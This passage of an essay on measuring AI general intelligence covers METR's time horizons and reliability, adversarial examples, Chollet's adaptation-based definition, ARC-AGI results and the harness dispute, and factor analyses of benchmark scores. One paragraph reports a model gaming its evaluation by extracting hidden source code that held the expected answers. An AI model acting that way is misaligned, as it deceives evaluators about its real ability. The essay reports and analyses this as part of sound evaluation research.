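METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also shows what happens when a tester demands more reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their average time as the length of each task. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is 80 per cent.

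| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (old task suite) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (new task suite) | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by two minutes. The estimates are too uncertain for a comparison of two models to show whether models were becoming more capable without becoming more dependable, and METR finds very similar trends at both levels over time.

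Inconsistency across repeated attempts also explains only part of the gap between the two horizons. METR found that, on tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. On the same assumption, it would succeed eight times in a row on about 33 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.4 per cent if it had an even chance on every task. Much of the apparent unreliability in the 50 per cent figure is therefore a stable difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

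For many jobs, even an 80 per cent success rate is too low. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The estimate would also depend heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds. With the same 50 per cent horizon but GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, it would be about a minute. Both figures are extrapolations, so they don't establish how long a task the model can be trusted with.

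The published horizons also have large uncertainties. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, the estimated 50 per cent horizon rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and by 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Two models with 80 per cent horizons of 5 and 25 minutes may therefore have nearly the same ability.

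Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which it exploited flaws in the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model could therefore get tasks marked as solved much more reliably than it solves them.

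In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

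Reliability may also be lower in ordinary work than on tidy test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. He found that the length of task AI completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so his comparison can't show how much of the shortfall comes from inconsistency.

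### Errors that no human would make

Demis Hassabis thinks consistency is one of the things AI systems still need for AGI. In podcast interviews in the summer of 2025, he contrasted their success on extremely hard mathematics with their mistakes on much simpler problems, and said that ordinary users shouldn't be able to find such flaws so easily. He suggested letting leading experts examine a system for a month or two, and calling it general only if they found no obvious flaw. His notion of consistency includes performing evenly across domains as well as reliably.

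The argument is persuasive because, when people are learning, a strange error can be evidence that an earlier success showed a narrower ability than it seemed to. If a student solved an olympiad problem but got a reworded school exercise wrong, a teacher would suspect that he had memorised the olympiad solution.

The best-known example comes from image recognition. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how to make a neural network mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a program takes the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each from 0 to 1. It adds some, subtracts the others, and labels the image "dog" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a cat gives −50. Someone who knows the program can brighten each pixel it adds and darken each pixel it subtracts by 0.01. Each change is too small to notice, but together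 they raise the total by 100, so the program labels the cat "dog".

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such classifiers had not learned the true concepts behind the labels, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, cited these images in 2018 as a sign that its apparent grasp of concepts is superficial.

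Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that conclusion. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that it fits on a single scale. They argue that a system built very differently from a brain should make different errors, so an error no human would make reveals a blind spot but doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence. People have blind spots too, such as our susceptibility to optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that we lack general intelligence, however ridiculous our mistakes might look to a being that didn't share them.

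They rely on a 2019 paper in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence that the altered images contain real information. The researchers altered images so that a network would misclassify them, relabelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training set looked full of mistakes, such as cats labelled as dogs. Yet the new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help to identify real dogs.

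This is a strong reply to the Potemkin argument, because the networks were using something that does predict the label. But the errors can still be harmful: a car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign endangers its driver, even if it was responding to a real statistical pattern.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make a limited claim, that one bizarre failure, or a small range of them, proves little. By their definition, a system with very many blind spots would be less general, since it would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments. Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore about how many flaws a general system may have and how easy those flaws may be to find. His test is probably too strict as it stands. Psychologists have found many flaws in human perception and reasoning over more than a century of searching, so people would pass only if the examiners didn't count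 the flaws that people share.

### Illusions, slips and human reliability

The comparison with illusions works best for errors that a system makes every time. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has arrowheads pointing inward. Nearly everyone sees the lines as unequal, even after measuring them. Similarly, a classifier may always mislabel a particular altered photograph, and a language model may always get a certain type of problem wrong.

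An agent that grants a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, given the same request and rules, has a different problem, similar to a human slip such as a typing error or a forgotten step. People make slips constantly and we don't deny them general intelligence, so occasional inconsistency can't disqualify a machine either. But people often notice their slips, and someone who knows about an illusion can check with a ruler. Newer models were no better at identifying which GAIA tasks they had failed. This is more worrying than the failures alone, because a system that can't identify its likely errors can't determine when to check its work.

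Illusions also rarely interfere with everyday life. The same is true of the altered photographs, since someone usually has to construct them. Sensitivity to wording interferes more often, because people reword requests all the time.

There is surprisingly little evidence about how reliably people complete the tasks that researchers give to AI. Rabanser and colleagues tested no people. METR did, but for most tasks it calculates a task's length from successful human attempts alone, so its time horizons don't compare models with humans who always succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that no human succeeded on some tasks, so METR had to estimate their length another way.

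If each attempt at a task takes an hour and half of them fail, a person needs two hours on average to get one success. The task is then harder than its official length suggests, and a model that solves it deserves more credit. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but hardly changes how fast they double.

Repeated trials are also hard to run with people. A model can start afresh each time, but a person who has just solved a problem remembers the solution, so a tester can learn little from her eighth attempt about how dependable she was on the first. Testing eight people once each avoids this, but the results reflect differences between people as well as how often each person makes mistakes. A tester could make a fairer comparison by giving one person many different tasks of similar difficulty over several weeks, and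 giving the model the same tasks.

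## Does general intelligence mean performing many tasks or learning new ones?

A tester can't usefully give a person the same problem eight times, because the person learns from it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a test of intelligence should measure this ability to learn, and that skill is only its product.

### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet argues that developers can give a program any amount of skill at a task they know in advance. One way is to build their own knowledge of the task into the program. An engineer who studies one type of IQ question, works out how to solve it and writes the method as code has shown that she is intelligent. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

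Another way is to supply a huge amount of data. A program could play a video game by searching a store of recorded situations for the most similar one and copying the move. With enough recordings it would play superbly, but it could do nothing else. Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

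The lookup program is an extreme case, though. Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, far too many to store, so a program that plays Go well must respond sensibly to positions unlike any it has encountered. High skill at a large enough task is therefore evidence of some generalisation, though weak evidence of skill at other tasks.

We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things. Chollet thinks this explains why people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. On his account, they have a point because the intelligence behind a chess program belonged to its designers, although many AI researchers think these critics are unfairly changing the standard.

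### From robustness to extreme generalisation

Chollet asks how far a system can go beyond what it has met before, and he counts what its developers have met as well. A tax program may never have processed a foreign pension, but if its developer wrote a rule for foreign pensions, the case is new only to the program. He calls success in situations that are new to both of them developer-aware generalisation, and he describes several levels:

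- **No generalisation.** A program plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, so nothing can surprise it.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new cases of a known task. For example, it tells cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers couldn't foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
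- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019, Chollet thought that only humans and possibly some other animals could do this.

He uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the tasks of human life, and doesn't think success at every task in the universe is a reasonable goal.

Flexibility in Chollet's sense demands more than flexibility in the ordinary sense, which a car's navigation system has. If the system's method provably finds the shortest route every time, Chollet would put it at the lowest level, because a new pair of addresses involves no uncertainty. A test with many tasks doesn't necessarily measure the higher levels either. If developers know the tasks beforehand, they can prepare the system for each one, and adding tasks only gives them more work.

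### Dividing by what the system already had

Chollet turns this into a formula, which in simplified form is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A task counts toward the total only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it, and it counts for less if the system reaches that level only some of the time. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value skill at it, so someone still has to decide which contexts matter.

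Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a system must change the simplest solution that fits its training cases to deal with later ones. Suppose the training cases are two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest program that fits them labels a point "true" if it is above zero. That program fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet takes this to show that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that seemed useless in the past.

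Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system starts with. Irrelevant knowledge counts for almost nothing, so an encyclopedia on butterflies barely affects a chess player's score. Experience is the relevant information in each training step that the learner has not yet absorbed. If one learner masters a task in ten steps of a course and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner, even if it completes the other ninety, and all hundred for the slow one.

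Suppose two systems learn to sort customer complaints by urgency and become equally good at it. System A needs 10 examples and System B needs 10,000. Chollet measures knowledge in bits of information, but the number of examples can serve as a rough unit here. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both systems.

| Case | System | Prior knowledge, in examples | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
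| Equal starts | A | 90 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Equal starts | B | 90 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| A starts with far more | A | 30,000 | 10 | 0.000017 |
| A starts with far more | B | 90 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |

A and B would get the same mark in every row on an ordinary test of skill. If both start with the same built-in knowledge, A is about a hundred times as intelligent as B by Chollet's measure. But if A's developers had built in knowledge worth 30,000 examples, B would be about three times as intelligent as A. The real gap would be wider, because built-in knowledge also lowers A's generalisation difficulty.

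A language model that sorts complaints after seeing ten examples could be learning a new task or performing one it already knew, depending on how many similar complaints it read in training. Nobody can calculate the answer exactly, because Chollet defines the quantities involved through Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. Legg and Hutter's weights have the same problem. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill, so that a tester only needs to count experience.

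*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of the broad everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right, since a judge who draws on forty years of cases to see what is wrong with a contract is using her intelligence even if she learns nothing new.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test to go with the definition. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. In one task, the first grid of each pair contains a damaged symmetrical pattern and the second shows it completed. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three attempts. The original test had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of which were secret.

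To keep prior knowledge equal, the tasks avoid language, learned symbols and facts. They require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think humans are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects hold together, agents have goals, and small quantities can be compared. Chollet expected a typical person to solve most of the tasks without practice.

For years AI did very badly on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, but in December 2024 the company's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent with an enormous computing budget, and later models have scored close to 100 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, at about $0.20 per task. The much more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored over 54 per cent at the end of 2025.

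Some of the competition's approaches fit Chollet's definition unusually well. *ARC Prize 2025* describes networks with only seven million parameters and no earlier training that performed competitively by repeatedly refining their answers to each task. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), used no neural network. Their program searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the grids, guided by hand-written detectors for features such as objects and symmetry. They report a score of 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per task. The detectors are prior knowledge, but of the kind the test allows.

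The first two tests give the test-taker all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing buttons and seeing what happens, then win a series of levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the second-best of ten people who tried the game for the first time. The ratio is squared, so a system that needs 100 actions where that person needed 10 gets 1 per cent for the level, and one that needs 12 gets 69 per cent. Beating that person earns no extra credit, and thinking doesn't lower the score because only actions in the game count.

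| Date in 2026 | Model and harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, official harness | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5, official harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the same two scores for OpenAI's Astra at the end of October. The scores don't establish that Astra leads every rival, since the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result when Astra came out.

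### One model, two scores

The dispute over the harness, the software around the model, began before Astra. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while producing a sixth as much output.

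In his reply in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost, but rules out a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An experiment with Duke University, which The Decoder described at the test's launch, shows how a harness's designers can, in Chollet's terms, do the generalising themselves. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the designers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't.

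By September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, was reporting results from two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort (the cost of each run is rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars):

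| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* focuses on the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the models used different harnesses, and admits making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

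The objection to the comparison is correct, but the headline goes too far. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two kinds of memory, it reached only 38.3 per cent. That test used the public games, which may differ in difficulty from the unpublished ones that ARC Prize used for Astra. Both the harness and the model therefore made a very large difference. The makers of another harness, Strands Agents, claim 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, compared with its official 30.16 per cent. If that figure holds up, memory and tools matter even more than Astra's results suggest, but it is the developers' figure for their own product.

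ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fairer way to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it, working out for itself what to write down. But a person who plays the games remembers her earlier thoughts without writing them down, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect.

### Adaptability, practice or an easy test?

The best evidence that Astra adapts is how few actions it needed. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The human median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it a harder standard than the typical player. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but now reports that it was wrong. Once a leading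 model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Even a score of 62.7 per cent may be better than it sounds, because OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A player who finished every level with 1.44 times the reference number of actions would score 48 per cent. The claim that people solve all the games means that at least one person solves each game.

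Astra's notes and code also suggest that it was working the games out, since a memorised solution would require neither. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording the lengths of mechanisms, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. When ARC Prize let it write code in a separate experiment, it built a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

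However, Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and the action count covers only experience inside the game. A company could write thousands of similar games and train a model on them for months, and the model might then need very few actions in the hidden ones. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't address how much of this practice it had. The hidden games do prevent simple memorisation, and ARC Prize reports that one entrant in its 2026 competition found that success on the public games did not reliably predict success on the leaderboard. But a model can practise a format without memorising answers, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should be impossible to practise for and should avoid tasks for which developers can produce new data at will. A small game is unlikely to meet that condition once four leading laboratories advertise their scores on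 the series.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and so don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. The early scores, however, understated the ability to learn, because the harness removed some of the memory that learning depends on. Part of the rise in scores since March came from fixing this problem.

The results support a fairly strong conclusion about a narrow range of tasks. Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar grid game from a small number of actions. This shows at least robustness, and probably flexibility within a category of games, since each game has different mechanics. Extreme generalisation would require success at tasks with a new format too. A tester could check for this by commissioning unfamiliar kinds of tasks after a model's training had finished and giving them to the model only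 once. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation, which Case and Danger already call ARC-AGI-4.

### Other definitions by adaptation

Before Chollet defined intelligence by adaptation, the AI researcher Pei Wang had defined it as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system, on his definition, has limited hardware, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody planned for. A sorting program with a proven method and enough time to run it is therefore not intelligent, even if it sorts perfectly. A test based on Wang's definition would interrupt a system with unexpected problems, allow too little time to solve them properly, and measure whether its responses improved over weeks. A system that was fairly bad at everything could still qualify as intelligent if it improved in this way.

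The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024) define the intelligence of an artificial system as its maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They classify success at tasks it has trained for as achievement or expertise. Their test would be much like a good IQ test, with unfamiliar problems and conditions that bring out the test-taker's best. This standard differs from reliability because a careless slip doesn't reduce what someone can do at her best. In practice, it is difficult to prove that a problem is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

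Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. The natural test would be a small research project in which the system has to choose an experiment and learn what causes what without wasting data or energy. ARC-AGI-3 tests some of these abilities, but its games always have a solution, while a scientist's question may not have an answer.

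Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are too specialised to be the model for general intelligence, and propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure how quickly it adapts to new tasks. They see this measure as a great advantage over definitions based on performance, which they think require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

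The advantage is smaller than they suggest. To check that a system can learn anything important, a tester still has to choose a sample of important tasks, and must now provide training as well as a test for each. Speed is also ambiguous, since it can mean taking less time or needing fewer attempts. Suppose one robot learns to pack boxes in two hours with 10,000 simulated attempts, and another takes two days with 50 real ones. A warehouse owner with fragile stock might well prefer the second. Without some control for prior knowledge, a system that could already do the task would rank as the fastest learner.

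Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead defines a system as adaptive to the extent that it needs no settings chosen by humans and still performs competitively across diverse tasks. Typical settings are the learning rate, the number of layers and the size of each batch of training data, and an ordinary project has at least fifty. Kriuk grants that large language models cover a huge variety of tasks, but argues that choosing a prompt or deciding which documents to retrieve is also a form of tuning, so the human has been "moved, not removed". A language model also can't change its own structure, for example by becoming a simple decision tree when that would suit the problem.

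Settings are an attractive measure because a tester could count them, but the count depends on which ones the tester can see. A finished product may have no visible settings because its makers chose hundreds of them before release. Treating every prompt as a setting is also odd, because a manager who explains a job clearly to a new employee is doing much the same thing, and we'd hardly say that the employee lacks adaptability because the explanation helped.

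### The case for performance

Most people who use a system want results. A patient with a rash wants the right diagnosis and does not care whether the doctor learned about the condition that morning or thirty years ago. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people want the system to do only the specified task.

Chollet's formula also gives supporters of performance an objection. A machine that could do every human task well when first switched on would have almost no generalisation difficulty left to overcome, so its intelligence would be close to zero. Chollet accepts that such a machine would score poorly and considers this the point of the measure. But anyone who wants to know how a machine could help or harm them will find it perverse to rank this one below a quick learner that has not yet learned anything.

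Nobody can observe learning except through performance. A teacher finds out whether her class has learned fractions by setting questions on fractions, and ARC measures adaptability by counting the puzzles solved and the actions taken. A test of adaptability is a performance test on unfamiliar tasks, with a record of how much help the test-taker had. Both sides therefore judge intelligence by results, but they disagree about which tasks to set and whether preparation matters.

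Broad training also makes unfamiliar tasks rarer. Suppose a heavily trained system succeeds at 95 per cent of familiar requests and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a more adaptable system succeeds at 85 per cent of both. If 2 per cent of requests are unfamiliar, the heavily trained system succeeds about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the adaptable one. It remains the better choice until unfamiliar requests make up about 12 per cent of the total.

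But that share doesn't stay constant. Laws, software and prices change, and if another 3 per cent of requests became unfamiliar each year, the trained system would lose its lead after a little more than three years. Its developers would retrain it before then, so the developers and the system together would be adaptable. Chollet notes that including the developer in the system removes the difference between what is new to the system and what is new to both. Retraining is enough for a customer who can wait for the next version, but it doesn't help a robot that meets a new kind of valve on the seabed. An average also treats all failures alike, but failures in unfamiliar situations, such as a new disease or a new type of fraud, are often the most damaging.

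### Learning that ends with the conversation

Training a language model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the model can still learn a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it until the conversation ends. Astra learned the ARC games this way. Whether this makes a system adaptable depends on the definition.

A system that forgets what it learned after each task can still count as intelligent under Chollet's definition. In his basic set-up, a system starts every task with only its built-in knowledge and doesn't need to keep anything for the next one, though he mentions lifelong learning as an extension. Wang's definition fits such a system much less well, because he understands adaptation as continuing for as long as the system runs.

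One objection is that learning from a prompt may not be learning at all. A model that translates a sentence into French after three examples surely knew French already, and only used the examples to identify which of its skills to apply. If the examples instead follow a code the tester has just invented, the model can't have known the answers and must work out something new to succeed. The ARC games are closer to the invented code. Testers can separate the two cases by comparing performance on a familiar rule with performance on an arbitrary rule of similar complexity.

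If a model works out something new, there is no good reason to exclude it from a definition based on results, even if the model later forgets it. A hotel night clerk who forgot everything at dawn but could relearn the job from the manual in ten minutes each evening would still check in the guests. The relearning would take about 60 hours a year, which the hotel might accept.

Forgetting does much more harm when one piece of learning builds on another. The clerk could never become fluent in Japanese by talking to Japanese guests, because no single night is long enough. Larger context windows let a model learn more before it forgets. Compaction and saved notes preserve some of what it learned beyond that point, and the rise in Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent shows how much this can help even within one game. Notes help less with things that are hard to write down, such as how a failing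 engine sounds.

Reynolds's index of durable learning tests whether a system retains a lesson for a week. A more demanding test would teach the system a skill on Monday and give it harder work that depends on that skill on Friday, with whatever notes it would have in normal use. ARC-AGI-3 does something like this on a small scale, because later levels of a game depend on what the player learned in earlier ones and carry more weight in the score. It doesn't measure whether learning one game makes a player quicker at the next. People would expect that of an apprentice, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage suggests that this ability was the one most clearly missing from the models of 2025.

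## Does broad success show a single underlying ability?

An employer whose apprentice quickly learns to repair one kind of engine will expect her to learn the next kind quickly too. He treats her success as evidence of an underlying ability that she will bring to other jobs. Defining intelligence by results doesn't require this inference, because the definition depends only on which jobs she can do, whether she uses one ability or many to do them.

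A worker who succeeds at many different jobs may have one general ability or many separate ones. Both explanations fit the jobs she has already done, but they lead to different predictions about jobs she hasn't tried. If one ability produced her successes, a few good tests are enough to predict much of her other work, but if many separate abilities did, she has to be tested on each new job.

### Generality, stability and realism

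Dhar and colleagues think that people who test AI for intelligence usually make three assumptions at once, and that only one of them is needed:

- **Generality.** A model should do well on average over the whole range of tasks it may meet.
- **Stability.** A fixed set of tasks can represent that range, now and later.
- **Realism.** A hidden property of the model produces its scores. In their formula, the property is a list of numbers, and each task has its own function that turns the list into a score.

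The argument for this uses a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them all. The stability engineer decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence", but fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

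Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, and their argument depends mostly on those stipulations. The stability engineer's robot fails because, unlike the generality engineer's robot, it never practised polo. If the three sports make incompatible demands on one robot, the generality engineer has the same problem as the realist. The formula for realism is also too weak to exclude anything here. If a robot scores 0.8 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo, its hidden list could be those three numbers, with each sport's function returning one of them. Realism becomes a substantive claim only if the hidden list has to be much shorter than the list of tasks.

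The thought experiment does illustrate that an evaluator can average a model's results without believing in a hidden ability, but it gives no reason to think that such an ability doesn't exist.

Dhar and colleagues also argue from data, comparing models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily more popular, and puzzle scores didn't match results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. The main text shows this in plots but gives no correlation coefficient. Votes depend on an answer's tone and length as well as the model's ability, and for years most models scored so close to zero on ARC-AGI that there were few differences to compare. Researchers who have calculated correlations across many models and tests have mostly found strong correlations.

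### One factor in the scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated 591 language models as test-takers and analysed their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, but found only one, a mixture of reading and knowledge.

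The similarity of the tests probably explains part of this. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge the narrow range, which is partly why they call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than AGI. They also leave open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement on the kinds of task they were trained for.

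Other researchers have found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent, although up to three factors are stronger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models in six domains of creativity and reports a factor that explains 81.5 per cent of the variance. This falls only to 76.8 per cent when the researchers control for the models' reasoning ability. If reasoning were the single underlying ability, controlling for it should have weakened the factor much more, unless reasoning was poorly measured.

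These percentages depend on the number of tests as well as on the correlations. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures most of the differences between models, has a share of

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance with five tests and 54 per cent with twelve. Even if five tests are uncorrelated, it explains 20 per cent. A high percentage from only a few tests is therefore weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it appears.

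In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute follows the first component over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from early 2019 to the end of 2025, but only 42 per cent of the combinations had a published score. Nineteen models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in those results. To compare periods, he left out the science benchmark:

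| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to a time when every company took the same approach, training larger models on more data. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some companies built models that reason at length or rely on tools.

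That story is plausible, but three to eight models per period are too few to establish it. When he adds the models one after another instead of separating the periods, the first component's share stays above 90 per cent throughout. His significance tests confirm only one factor. Benchmark ceilings could also produce a fall in that share. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, so the correlations drop even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

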